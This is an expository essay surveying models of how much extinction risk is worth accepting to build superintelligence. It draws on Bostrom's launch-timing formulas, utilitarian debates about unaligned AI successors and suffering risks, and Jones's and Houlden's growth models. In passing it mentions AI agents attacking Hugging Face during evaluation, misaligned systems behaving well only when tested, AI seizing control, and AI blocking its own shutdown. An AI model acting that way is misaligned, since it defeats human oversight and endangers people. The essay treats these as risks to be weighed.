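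The value of the AIs' future then depends mainly on how much of their resources they would use in this way. If they devoted 1% to creating good lives, with the same hundredfold advantage, their future would be worth 1.99, or about 18% as much as the human one. If they devoted 20%, it would be worth 20.8, nearly twice as much as the human one. If G is 100 and the baseline is 60, the 1% case raises the break-even risk from 40% to 49%. In the 20% case, a total utilitarian would not regard the loss of human control as a catastrophe.

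Barnett answered that happiness counts just as much when it is pursued selfishly, so an AI that makes itself blissful adds as much welfare as one that creates another blissful AI. Greenblatt agreed that the motive didn't matter, but thought selfish beings would create too few minds. There are only about ten billion people, and making each of them as happy as possible would take a tiny fraction of the available resources. Barnett saw this small population as another reason to doubt that human control is best, since unaligned AIs might be far more numerous.

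Greenblatt seems right that by-products would matter little if anyone were seriously trying to create good lives, but this does not establish that people would try harder than AIs. That claim relies on his expectation that thoughtful people would come to agree with him after long reflection, while training might leave AIs with odd and specific goals. Even an AI that wanted to create good experiences might have a different idea of what makes them good, and produce a hundredth as much value by his standards.

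Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, offered a simple model to support human control. In it, someone could build a million possible sets of values from human moral concepts. Humanity holds 1,000 of them, including yours, and an unaligned AI population holds a random 1,000. The AIs' selection has only a one in a thousand chance of including yours, so on average your values would have a thousand times more influence under human control. The advantage is smaller if, as Barnett believes, many other sets of values would lead to futures you also think are good.

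Another reader of Barnett's essay argued that a total utilitarian should prefer alignment because it keeps options open. If people later decided that AI successors would make a better future, they could still create them, but they could not take back control from an AI that had seized it. Barnett replied that this argument gives special weight to human judgement, and that people die while they wait. The option also has value only if whoever is in control would be willing to use it.

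### Outcomes worse than extinction

Researchers use the term suffering risks, or s-risks, for events that would cause suffering on a vastly larger scale than anything that has happened on Earth. People or AIs might create enormous numbers of digital workers that feel pain or fear. They might spread ecosystems full of suffering animals to other planets. Rival AIs might carry out threats to torture beings their opponents care about.

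Lukas Gloor, who has written about priorities for people most concerned with suffering, considers extremely good futures much more likely than extremely bad ones, because a future civilization would try to create the good ones, while the bad ones require things to go wrong in very specific ways. But a small chance of an extremely bad future can still dominate B if that future is bad enough, or if someone gives suffering more weight than happiness.

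Suppose a catastrophe has a 99% chance of leaving nothing and a 1% chance of leading to a future with as much suffering as success would bring happiness. If success is worth 100 and suffering counts the same as happiness, that future is worth −100 and B is −1. Someone who gives suffering 100 times as much weight would put B at −100.

| Weight of suffering compared with happiness | B | Break-even risk if the baseline is 10 | Break-even risk if the baseline is 60 |
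|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 89% | 40% |
| 10 | −10 | 82% | 36% |
| 100 | −100 | 45% | 20% |

There is no agreed way to compare suffering with happiness, so a weight of 100 is not necessarily extreme. Gloor guessed that a person would have to give extreme suffering very roughly 100, or perhaps 1,000, times the weight of extreme happiness before preventing it became a higher priority than creating very good futures. The table's figures also apply to someone who weighs the two equally but expects the bad future to contain 10 or 100 times as much suffering.

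We assumed in the table that vast suffering could happen only after a catastrophe. If it were equally likely in every future, it would lower G, B and S by the same amount and leave the break-even risk unchanged. So we need to know how much *more* likely it is when people lose control. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding reports that Brian Tomasik, who has long written about future suffering, gives only a 52% probability that human-controlled advanced AI would lead to less expected suffering than uncontrolled AI. Vinding's reasons for pessimism about human control include people's moral failings and the competitive pressures that would exist whoever was in charge.

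Tomasik could be almost evenly split on which future has less suffering and still think the difference in suffering is huge. But if he is right to be unsure, fear of vast suffering gives no clear reason to set B far below G. It might instead be a reason to avoid superintelligence altogether. Suppose the technology makes vast suffering possible whether or not people control it, and this lowers G from 100 to 0 and B from 0 to −100. If the baseline stays at 10, building is worse than the baseline even with no risk of losing control.

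Partial success at alignment could also make a failure worse. Discussing aliens, Soares observed that minds that share some of our values can produce both better and worse futures than minds with nothing in common with us, because they are more likely to care about conscious experience and so to create it. The same may be true of a nearly aligned AI. Suppose success is worth 100, and better methods lower the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 50% but change the average value of a catastrophe from 0 to −100. The expected value of building would then fall from 20 to 0. There is little evidence that the effect is close to this large, but the possibility is a reason to consider how a system might fail as well as how likely it is to fail.

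### How good success would be

Soares is nearly certain that a superintelligence would bring about a strong utopia if people aimed it at what they would ideally want. But companies mostly train their systems to carry out tasks in the way users prefer, which is easier to test and sell. An AI could do this perfectly for a tobacco company or a secret police force. Carlsmith's definition of solved alignment also allows a tyrant to be the one who benefits. G must therefore be an average over all these uses of an obedient superintelligence, and it will be well below Soares's figure if many are bad or merely wasteful.

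Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* criticizes the common view that the future will be close to perfect if people solve alignment and worthless if they don't. For example, a small group might use aligned AI to seize power. If this happened in 20% of the futures where alignment worked, and those futures were worth nothing, G would fall from 100 to 80. With a baseline of 60 and a catastrophe at 0, the break-even risk would fall from 40% to 25%.

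Even without a tyrant, people might lose most of the possible value. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) argues that even a society that survives could easily miss the best futures. People today may be committing serious moral wrongs without knowing it, as slave-owning societies did. A rich and peaceful civilization could make similar mistakes on a far larger scale, perhaps by mistreating digital minds or leaving most of the universe unused when it could support good lives.

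One of MacAskill's reasons is that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, so that doing badly on any one of them greatly reduces the total. Suppose there are five factors, such as how well people treat digital minds and how wisely they use distant galaxies, and society gets 60% of the way to the ideal on each. It would achieve 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of the possible value. If the factors added up instead, it would achieve 60%. MacAskill calls a moral view "fussy" if it counts only a narrow range of futures as close to the best. Someone with a less demanding view, such as that a long and happy life for everyone is nearly as good as possible, has much less reason to worry.

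On a fussy view, a small chance of an exceptionally good future can make up most of G. If success had a 5% chance of leading to a future worth 10,000 and otherwise led to one worth 100, its average value would be 595, and the exceptional future would account for 84% of that. A slight increase in the chance of the exceptional future would then matter more than a large improvement to the ordinary one.

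The physicist Michael Nielsen objected in 2025 to treating alignment as the main goal. He thinks the deeper danger is the power that superintelligence would give to whoever uses it. The knowledge of biology needed to cure diseases is also enough to create them, and an aligned system would give its users that knowledge. Developers can train a system to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with a copy of an openly released model can retrain it to comply. Nielsen adds that alignment work speeds up the development of these capabilities by making AI more attractive to customers.

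Even a low yearly risk from this source would be serious if it lasted. At 0.5% a year, a civilization has about a 61% chance of surviving a century and only about an 8% chance of surviving five centuries. If aligned AIs helped people defend themselves well enough to cut the yearly risk to 0.05%, the chance of surviving five centuries would be about 78%. The value of success thus depends on whether superintelligence helps defenders more than attackers, which alignment alone doesn't determine.

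A low G does not always weaken the case for building now. If people would waste 90% of the possible value no matter when they built superintelligence, G and S might shrink in the same proportion, and with B at zero the break-even risk would stay the same. It would change if people used a delay to prepare to use superintelligence better. Suppose that building now would achieve 10% of the possible value if it went well, while waiting has a 60% chance of achieving 20% and otherwise achieves nothing. Waiting is then worth 12%, so it is better even if building now carries no risk. But if worse people gained power during the delay, and waiting had a 60% chance of achieving only 5%, it would be worth 3%, and building now would be better at any risk below 70%.

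## Counting only people alive today

Those examples depend on scores for the whole future, and there is no agreed way to assign them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026), Bostrom asked a narrower question: when should people launch a superintelligence if all that matters is how long and how well the people alive now will live? He also set aside more exotic matters such as aliens and digital minds. Success, catastrophe and the baseline can then all be measured by the length and quality of people's lives, which are much easier to put into numbers.

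### The operation and the 97%

Bostrom compares superintelligence to heart surgery. A sensible patient would ask how dangerous the operation is, how much it would improve their life, and whether a better surgeon will be available soon.

His first model leaves out the possibility that waiting could make a launch safer, so the choice is between launching now and never launching. It gives a break-even risk of about 97%. The model assumes that people have 40 years left without superintelligence, roughly the gap between life expectancy worldwide (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). It assumes they have 1,400 years left after a successful launch, based on the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is roughly 0.07% a year (1 / 0.0007 ≈ 1,400).

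The general version allows for quality of life. Let x be the probability that launching kills everyone at once. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before launch and m₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be how good a year of life is before and after. Launching now is better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

| Quality of life after a successful launch | Break-even risk if success gives 1,400 years | Break-even risk if success gives 60 years |
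|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

The 97% depends mostly on how much superintelligence would lengthen and improve lives. If it added only 20 years to the average life and made it no better, the break-even risk would be 33%. The break-even risk would also be lower if few people got the extra years. If one person in ten lived 1,400 more years and everyone else lived 40, the average would be 176 years and the break-even risk 77%. But Bostrom points out that these are limits on the chance that everyone dies. The tolerable chance of *misalignment* could be higher, since a misaligned AI might leave people alive.

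### Now, later or never

Comparing a launch of superintelligence today with never launching it leaves out the option of launching later. Suppose that launching today carries a 50% risk of killing everyone, and that ten years of research would cut this to 20%. We also assume, as in Bostrom's models, that each person's yearly risk of death is 1/40 until the launch and 1/1,400 after a successful one.

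The average person gets 40 more years of life if people never launch superintelligence, and 0.5 × 1,400, or 700, if they launch it now. If they wait ten years, about 78% of those alive today (e^(−10/40)) live to see the launch. The average person then gets about 9 years of life during the wait and 0.78 × 0.8 × 1,400, or about 872, from the launch, for a total of about 881.

| Choice | Expected years of life |
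|---|---|
| Never launch | 40 |
| Launch now at 50% risk | 700 |
| Launch in ten years at 20% risk | 881 |

Building now is far better than never building, but worse than building later. When the alternative is building later rather than never, the baseline S in the three-outcome formula rises from 40 to 881, so the break-even risk falls from 97% to (1,400 − 881) / 1,400, or 37%. The risk of building now and the benefit if it succeeds stay the same. Anyone who uses the 97% figure to argue for building now is assuming that the only alternative is never to build.

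If ten years of research lowered the risk only to 40%, waiting would be worth about 663 years, and launching now would be better.

### How long to wait

Bostrom then lets the risk shrink by the same fraction every year. If it starts at p₀ and declines at a continuous rate r, life expectancy for a launch after t years is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years it would then bring. The best time to launch is

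t* = (1 / r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately if this is negative. This means that people should wait until the remaining risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r). Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but about 2.5% of people die before they can benefit from it. As the risk gets smaller, there is less left to remove, and eventually the deaths cost more than the extra safety is worth. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, people should launch when the risk reaches 19%. If it removes 50% a year, they should hold out for about 3%.

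The table gives the best wait for several starting risks.

| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now | 95% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
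| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years. This is apparently a misprint, since his formula gives 31.4.)

The waits are longest when the risk is high and safety improves slowly, but not too slowly. If safety improves quickly, people soon get most of the benefit of waiting. If it doesn't improve at all, waiting has no benefit, and even a launch at 95% risk gives people 70 expected years instead of the 40 they would have without a launch. At 99% risk, a launch gives only 14, so it would be better never to launch.

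### Impatience, better lives and diminishing returns

Measuring outcomes by life expectancy gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as a year now. Bostrom drops this assumption and discounts future years at 3% a year. A remaining life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 years at present value, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. He next supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life today. Finally, he allows for diminishing marginal utility by making the value of a life proportional to its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power 0.74.

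Each row in the table below adds one assumption to those in the rows above. The waiting times are his, and the break-even risks follow from his formulas.

| Assumption | Break-even risk, now against never | Best wait if the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Plain years of life | 97% | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | 72% | 6.7 years |
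| Diminishing marginal utility | 61% | 8.4 years |

These assumptions strongly affect the choice between launching now and never launching, but have much less effect on how long people should wait. With only the discount rate added, launching now at 50% risk is worse than never launching. The best wait increases by only about two years, because the main trade-off is still between the risk of dying before the launch and the risk of dying because of it.

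Even an infinitely good future would not always justify launching at once. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, people should wait if the risk is above 34%, because waiting increases their chance of reaching that future. A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the best wait, depending on how good life is after launch. If life after launch is no better than life today, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If it is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

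The assumption about diminishing returns is fairly mild. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. With an exponent of 0.74, twice the lifespan is worth only about 1.7 times as much, so someone with these preferences would refuse. But they would accept a coin flip for 2.6 times their remaining lifespan, which many people would also turn down. He takes the exponent from research on how people value length of life, but that research provides little evidence about how much anyone would value their thousandth year. With this exponent, the best time to launch in the last row of the table is when the risk has fallen to about 21%.

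### Pausing with the finished system

Waiting may be more useful after the system exists than before, because researchers can then examine the system itself in a restricted setting instead of studying only its weaker predecessors. They can also use its abilities to speed up the work. Bostrom therefore expects rapid progress on safety at that point, then slower progress as researchers run out of easy problems.

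In one of his scenarios, the system will be ready in five years, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% a year for one more year, and 5% a year or less after that. If a launch today would carry a 50% risk, the risk would be 39% when the system was ready, 27% after the next 0.3 years, and 20% a year later. With all the assumptions in the last table, the best time to launch is at that 20% point, after a pause of 1.3 years. The best pause is about nine months for a starting risk of 20% and five years for a starting risk of 95%.

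People would do better still if they could also shorten the first stage. In the same scenario, the best plan is to skip the five years and launch 1.3 years from now, at a risk of about 26%. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The argument for hurrying depends on the burst of progress being just as large if the system arrived five years early. This might be wrong if researchers need those years to learn what to look for. The model also leaves out the risk of an AI catastrophe before the launch. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were only being evaluated, so a finished system might also do harm during the pause. Bostrom thinks the leading developer is at most a few months ahead, so a pause of 1.3 years would probably require its competitors to stop too.

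The best length for the pause also depends on the death rate while it lasts. If medical advances cut mortality to 1/1,400 as soon as the system was ready, the best pause for a starting risk of 50% would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years. If mortality doubled instead, perhaps because weaker AI had helped someone make new biological weapons, the best pause for a starting risk of 80% would fall from 2.2 to 1.3 years.

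Bostrom says none of this supports a particular policy by itself, since a badly designed pause could be worse than no pause. For example, it might push development into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban.

### Letting tests decide

So far the developers have known how large the risk is. In another version of the model, they know only that the finished system started with one of seven equally likely risks between 1% and 99%, averaging 50%. They test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The probability that it fails a test equals its risk at the time. At the first test, the average risk is 40%. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%.

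The best plan is then to decide when to launch based on test results instead of setting a date in advance. In a scenario where the system is ready now, the average wait is 1.4 years if the system started with a 1% risk and 8.9 years if it started with a 99% risk. Overall, the tests increase the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a similar scenario with faster safety progress, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because people can stop waiting once a system looks safe enough. The average risk at launch then rises from 15.4% to 16.9%, but people are better off on balance.

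Bostrom notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. The tests also have to detect danger, which they might not do if a misaligned system behaved well only while being tested.

### The old, the sick and the poor

Remaining life expectancy varies widely around the average of 40 years. The next table repeats the comparison between launching now at 50% risk and launching in ten years at 20% risk for people with different life expectancies.

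| Years left without superintelligence | Expected years if launched now | Expected years if launched in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 700 | 156 |
| 20 | 700 | 687 |
| 40 | 700 | 881 |
| 60 | 700 | 957 |

People with less than about 21 years left to live do better if superintelligence is launched now, and everyone else does better if it is launched later. Poor or unhappy people also have more reason to want an early launch, because they have less to lose if it goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well.

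Some moral views give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Suppose that 10% of people expect to live 5 more years and the rest expect to live 60. Waiting then gives a higher average life expectancy than launching now, 877 years compared with 700. Giving each person in the first group more than about 4.3 times as much weight as each person in the second would favour launching now. Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worse-off generally shortens the best wait. He says people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

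The old are not obviously worse off, however, since they have already had more life than the young. To test this idea, he imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, with only one dose available. He doubts that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because they have lived less so far, and he prefers to compare how many years people have left or how long their whole lives will be.

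Bostrom also considers the view that about seventy years is a full life and that living much longer adds little. On this view, success would be less valuable and the young would get more weight, so people should wait considerably longer. He rejects it because he thinks people find extreme old age unattractive mainly because of illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

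### Objections to the mathematics

When Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, readers raised many objections, some of them to the mathematics. One reader complained that 1,400 years was an arbitrary figure, and that a million would make launching immediately the best choice in all but extreme cases. Using a million years would raise the first model's break-even risk from 97% to 99.996%, but would hardly change the best time to launch. For a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait would go from 9.4 to 9.1 years.

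Another reader worried that if waiting three years is the best choice under the model, the same would be true next year, and so on forever. But the risk falls while people wait, so it eventually reaches the fixed level at which they should launch. The wait would be endless if the risk stayed the same. Bostrom does see a danger that people might keep delaying anyway, as a swimmer at the edge of cold water might keep deciding to get in later.

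### Objections about what people want

Most of the other replies accept the calculation but reject its premises. Häggström doubts that people want to maximize their life expectancy. He imagines asking an average person what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects them to swear at him rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He says it would be paternalistic to override this reaction on the grounds that people are confused about their own interests, and he would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built a superintelligence.

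Bostrom considers how much people care about one another. Grandparents might accept a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but young people might want an earlier one for the sake of their parents, and he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. Häggström points out that this covers only concern for people alive today.

Changing the values of the outcomes can account for wider preferences. If people thought the end of humanity was as bad as losing another 1,400 years of their own lives, in addition to their own deaths, B would be −1,400 instead of 0, and the break-even risk for launching now instead of never would fall from 97% to 49%. To bring it down to 1%, B would have to be about −135,000. The risk would reach 1% much more easily if people cared less about a very long life, because success would then be worth little more than the baseline. Häggström's imaginary respondent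 may not want to live to 1,000.

Readers on LessWrong made similar objections. One said that people also want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and want to live in a world they can understand. Another compared counting only the living to the attitude of someone who doesn't mind killing other people to avoid dying, and said that on this view earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. That slightly overstates the implication, because a 1% chance of living 1,400 years is worth only 14 years. But a 5% chance is worth 70, so under the model our ancestors should have accepted a 95% risk of extinction if their only alternative was never to try.

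Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse this view all things considered. He regards it as one possible part of a more complicated ethics and wants to know what it implies. Another commenter defended it, arguing that most people care mainly about themselves and their living family and friends. This is a good reason to give living people a lot of weight, but not a good reason to give everything else no weight.

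Giving even a little weight to things other than the life expectancy of people alive today can greatly change how long it is best to wait. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be 6% instead of 19%.

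A reader raised a separate objection to the 97% figure. In a footnote, Bostrom says the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. The first model therefore gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to a certainty that 97% of people die so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The reader thought almost everyone would find the second option horrifying. The first is even worse for anyone who cares at all whether humanity survives.

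Bostrom replied that the model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy, and that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. His later models take more into account. He added that killing a random group of people may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected results are the same. The reader answered that the later models have the same problem at lower levels of risk. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32%. The arithmetic is right in both cases, but they disagree about whether a gain in years for some people can make up for the deaths of others.

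### People who are dying now

The strongest part of the argument for haste is that people will die while everyone waits. Yudkowsky thinks ordinary medicine, narrow AI and brain preservation give the dying better odds than a rogue superintelligence would. He compares rushing ahead to jumping off a cliff because the altitude makes you uncomfortable, instead of looking for a path down the mountain.

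These proposals keep the model's method but change its inputs. If better medicine raised the average remaining life from 40 to 80 years, never launching would be worth 80 years instead of 40, and waiting ten years would be worth about 998 instead of 881. Launching now at 50% risk would still be worth 700. Better medicine reduces what is lost by waiting, but does little to support never launching.

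Bostrom agrees that a medical breakthrough could greatly change the answer. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch. One LessWrong reader objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely this is, even though he models progress on AI safety in detail. He does give reasons to expect slow progress, since new treatments have to go through long trials and then reach billions of people. Still, an estimate of the probability of such a breakthrough would be more useful than another scenario for safety research.

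Medicine that arrives in ten years won't help someone who will die this year. If people launch superintelligence now at 50% risk, that person has a 50% chance of surviving. If they launch it in ten years at 20% risk, the person's chance is 80% multiplied by the chance that preservation and revival work. Waiting is better for that person only if the chance of successful preservation and revival is above 62.5%. If the risk today were 95%, anything above 6.25% would be enough. Yudkowsky's advice to the dying therefore makes sense if the risk is as high as he believes, but is much less convincing at 50%.

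Preservation could also affect the best time to launch for everyone. In the basic model, launching immediately is best if the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year. Waiting becomes better once roughly half of the people who die before the launch can expect a successful superintelligence to revive them. Bostrom told a LessWrong reader that present techniques have at least a somewhat decent chance of being good enough already, but that hardly anyone uses them and the social obstacles look formidable. Unless many more people use them, almost everyone who dies during the wait will be lost even if the techniques work.

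## Economic models of growth against extinction risk

Bostrom's models measure the benefit of superintelligence mostly in years of life. Economists have also asked how large a risk of extinction is worth taking for a much richer world. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) found that the answer depends mainly on how quickly extra wealth stops improving people's lives, and on whether AI would also help them live longer.

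### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's simpler model, people can switch on an AI, run it for some years and then switch it off for good. While it is on, consumption per person (roughly, what people spend on goods and services) grows by 10% a year, compared with about 2% a year in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year the AI runs, there is also a 1% risk that it kills everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that the survivors' consumption then stays the same for ever.

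Let g be the growth rate while the AI is on, δ the yearly risk of extinction, and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. US policymakers value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million. This is about $250,000 a year, or six times the average American's yearly consumption of about $40,000, so v starts at 6. Running the AI for another year gains g and costs δ × v, so people should leave it on as long as

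v < g / δ

With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 10, so it is worth switching the AI on while v is below 10. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and each extra dollar matters less to them. They should switch the AI off when v reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When a person's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to half its previous level if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3. A coefficient of 1 gives logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare.

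| Coefficient γ | Best time to run the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, g / δ is 5, which is below 6, so people should never switch the AI on, whichever of these coefficients they have. The decision changes abruptly as the risk rises. With logarithmic utility, they should run the AI for 40 years at a yearly risk of 1%, but not at all at 1.7%.

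Jones says that his two risk figures are "completely made up". The growth rate matters as much as the risk, because when to stop depends only on the ratio of the two. If growth were 30% a year, a yearly risk of 2% would be worth taking for 30 years with logarithmic utility, at a total risk of 45%. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, it would be worth taking for nearly three years, at a total risk of about 5%.

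For superintelligence, the more doubtful assumption is that people can turn the technology off. The model suits a technology that might cause a fatal accident in any year but otherwise stays under control, whereas a misaligned superintelligence might prevent people from turning it off.

### The break-even risk of a single launch

Jones's richer model has no off switch. People decide once whether to launch, and face the whole risk immediately. If they survive, consumption grows faster for ever, and the death rate may fall too. Extinction counts as zero, so launching is better than never launching if (1 − δ) × U(with AI) is greater than U(without AI), where δ is now the one-time risk and U is the total welfare of everyone who lives, with later years discounted. The break-even risk is therefore

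δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

This is the three-outcome formula with B set to zero. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the same idea in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023). His "Faust parameter" is the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and he said it might be as high as 0.02. Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the risk, which he also put at around 2%.

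To calculate U, Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. He also discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births. Death and discounting together make each year count for 2% less than the one before. With a coefficient of 2, the welfare from a year of life at c times today's consumption is

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

A person's annual welfare is 6 today and can never reach 7, however rich people become. If consumption grows at a constant rate g, total welfare per person alive today is 7 / 0.02 − 1 / (0.02 + g). If AI halves the death rate, 0.02 becomes 0.015 in both terms.

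| Future | Total welfare | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 325 | |
| 10% growth | 342 | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 350 | 7.1% |
| Half the death rate, growth still 2% | 438 | 26% |
| Half the death rate and 10% growth | 458 | 29% |
| Half the death rate and infinite consumption | 467 | 30% |

The row with longer lives but ordinary growth is not one of Jones's cases, but it follows from his formula. His own table also covers other coefficients:

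| Coefficient γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

### Why infinite wealth is worth so little

In Jones's model, utility has an upper bound whenever the coefficient is above 1. With a coefficient of 2, even infinite consumption would raise the welfare from a year of life only from 6 to 7. Launching therefore risks 6 to gain 1, which would justify a risk of up to one in seven, or 14%, if consumption would not grow otherwise. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring half of that gain anyway, after discounting, which lowers the break-even risk to 7.1%.

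Jones said in Stanford GSB's *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (2024) that 10% growth would be "just as good as a singularity", meaning infinite growth. But with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, 10% growth brings only two-thirds of the benefit of infinite growth.

If the coefficient is 1 or less, there is no upper limit, and infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that a large literature in economics uses coefficients above 1.

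But the upper limit may not be fixed. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, Houlden (2024) relays the economist Philip Trammell's point that unlimited wealth buys a better life today than it did a thousand years ago, because there are new medicines and other products to buy. AI might raise the limit in the same way. If it immediately raised the limit from 7 to 14, and nothing else ever would, the break-even risk for 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 53%. The low break-even risks for growth therefore depend on the assumption that superintelligence would mostly give people more of what money can already buy.

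### Longer lives and the weight of the future

The limit on the value of getting richer doesn't apply to longer life, which adds years instead of making each year richer. An extra year adds between 6 and 7 units of welfare, however rich people already are. Jones describes longer life and extinction risk as "in the same units", since both change how much life there is. With a coefficient of 2, halving the death rate justifies a 26% extinction risk even if growth stays at 2%, and raising growth to 10% adds only three percentage points.

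This also explains most of the gap between Jones's figures and Bostrom's 97%. Jones assumes that AI would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, while Bostrom assumes that it would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. With Bostrom's death rates and no discounting, Jones's model also gives a break-even risk of 97%, even with a coefficient of 2. With a 1% discount rate, it gives 72%. The two models therefore value a longer life in largely the same way, but use different assumptions about how much superintelligence would lengthen it.

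Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the break-even risk. When Jones lowers his discount rate, net of births, from 1% to −0.45%, the break-even risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives. It falls because ordinary growth would eventually make people almost as well off, so the gain from AI is temporary, while the loss from extinction is permanent.

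If AI also halves the death rate, the break-even risk rises from 30% to 91%. The model holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster permanently. The weight on each later year then falls by 0.05% a year instead of 0.55%, and the future as a whole counts about eleven times as much.

Jones argues that the result does not depend on this endless population growth. In his example, the same number of people are born every year, and AI doubles how long they live, so twice as many people are alive at any time. This supports his claim that concern for the future can favour a gamble on longer lives, but the highest extinction risk that someone who wants the most total welfare would accept falls from 91% to 50%.

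### Growth without AI, and the option to wait

Jones's simpler model overstates the benefit of running the AI because it assumes that growth stops when people switch the AI off. Houlden assumes instead that the economy keeps growing at 2% a year without it. If utility is almost logarithmic and the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction each year, this change reduces how long it is best to run the AI from 37 years to 15. If the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2, the time falls from 4.5 years to zero, unless people discount the future by more than 7% a year.

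Houlden also considers a pause that makes the AI safer. The AI now brings 30% growth and starts with a yearly risk of 1%, which a six-month pause reduces by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause is worthwhile only if extra wealth loses its value slowly and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%, while in some others it lowers it by around 0.4%.

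Houlden then lets people choose how long to pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. The original table showed pauses of 5 and 13 years in some cases, but none if extra wealth lost its value quickly. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error in the code had sometimes kept it from finding the best choice, and that the corrected version gives pauses in cases where the original had none.

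The correction makes sense because, with a coefficient of 2, people lose little by getting rich a year later. If they discount the future by 2% a year and the risk falls by 10% a year, at least a short pause makes them better off.

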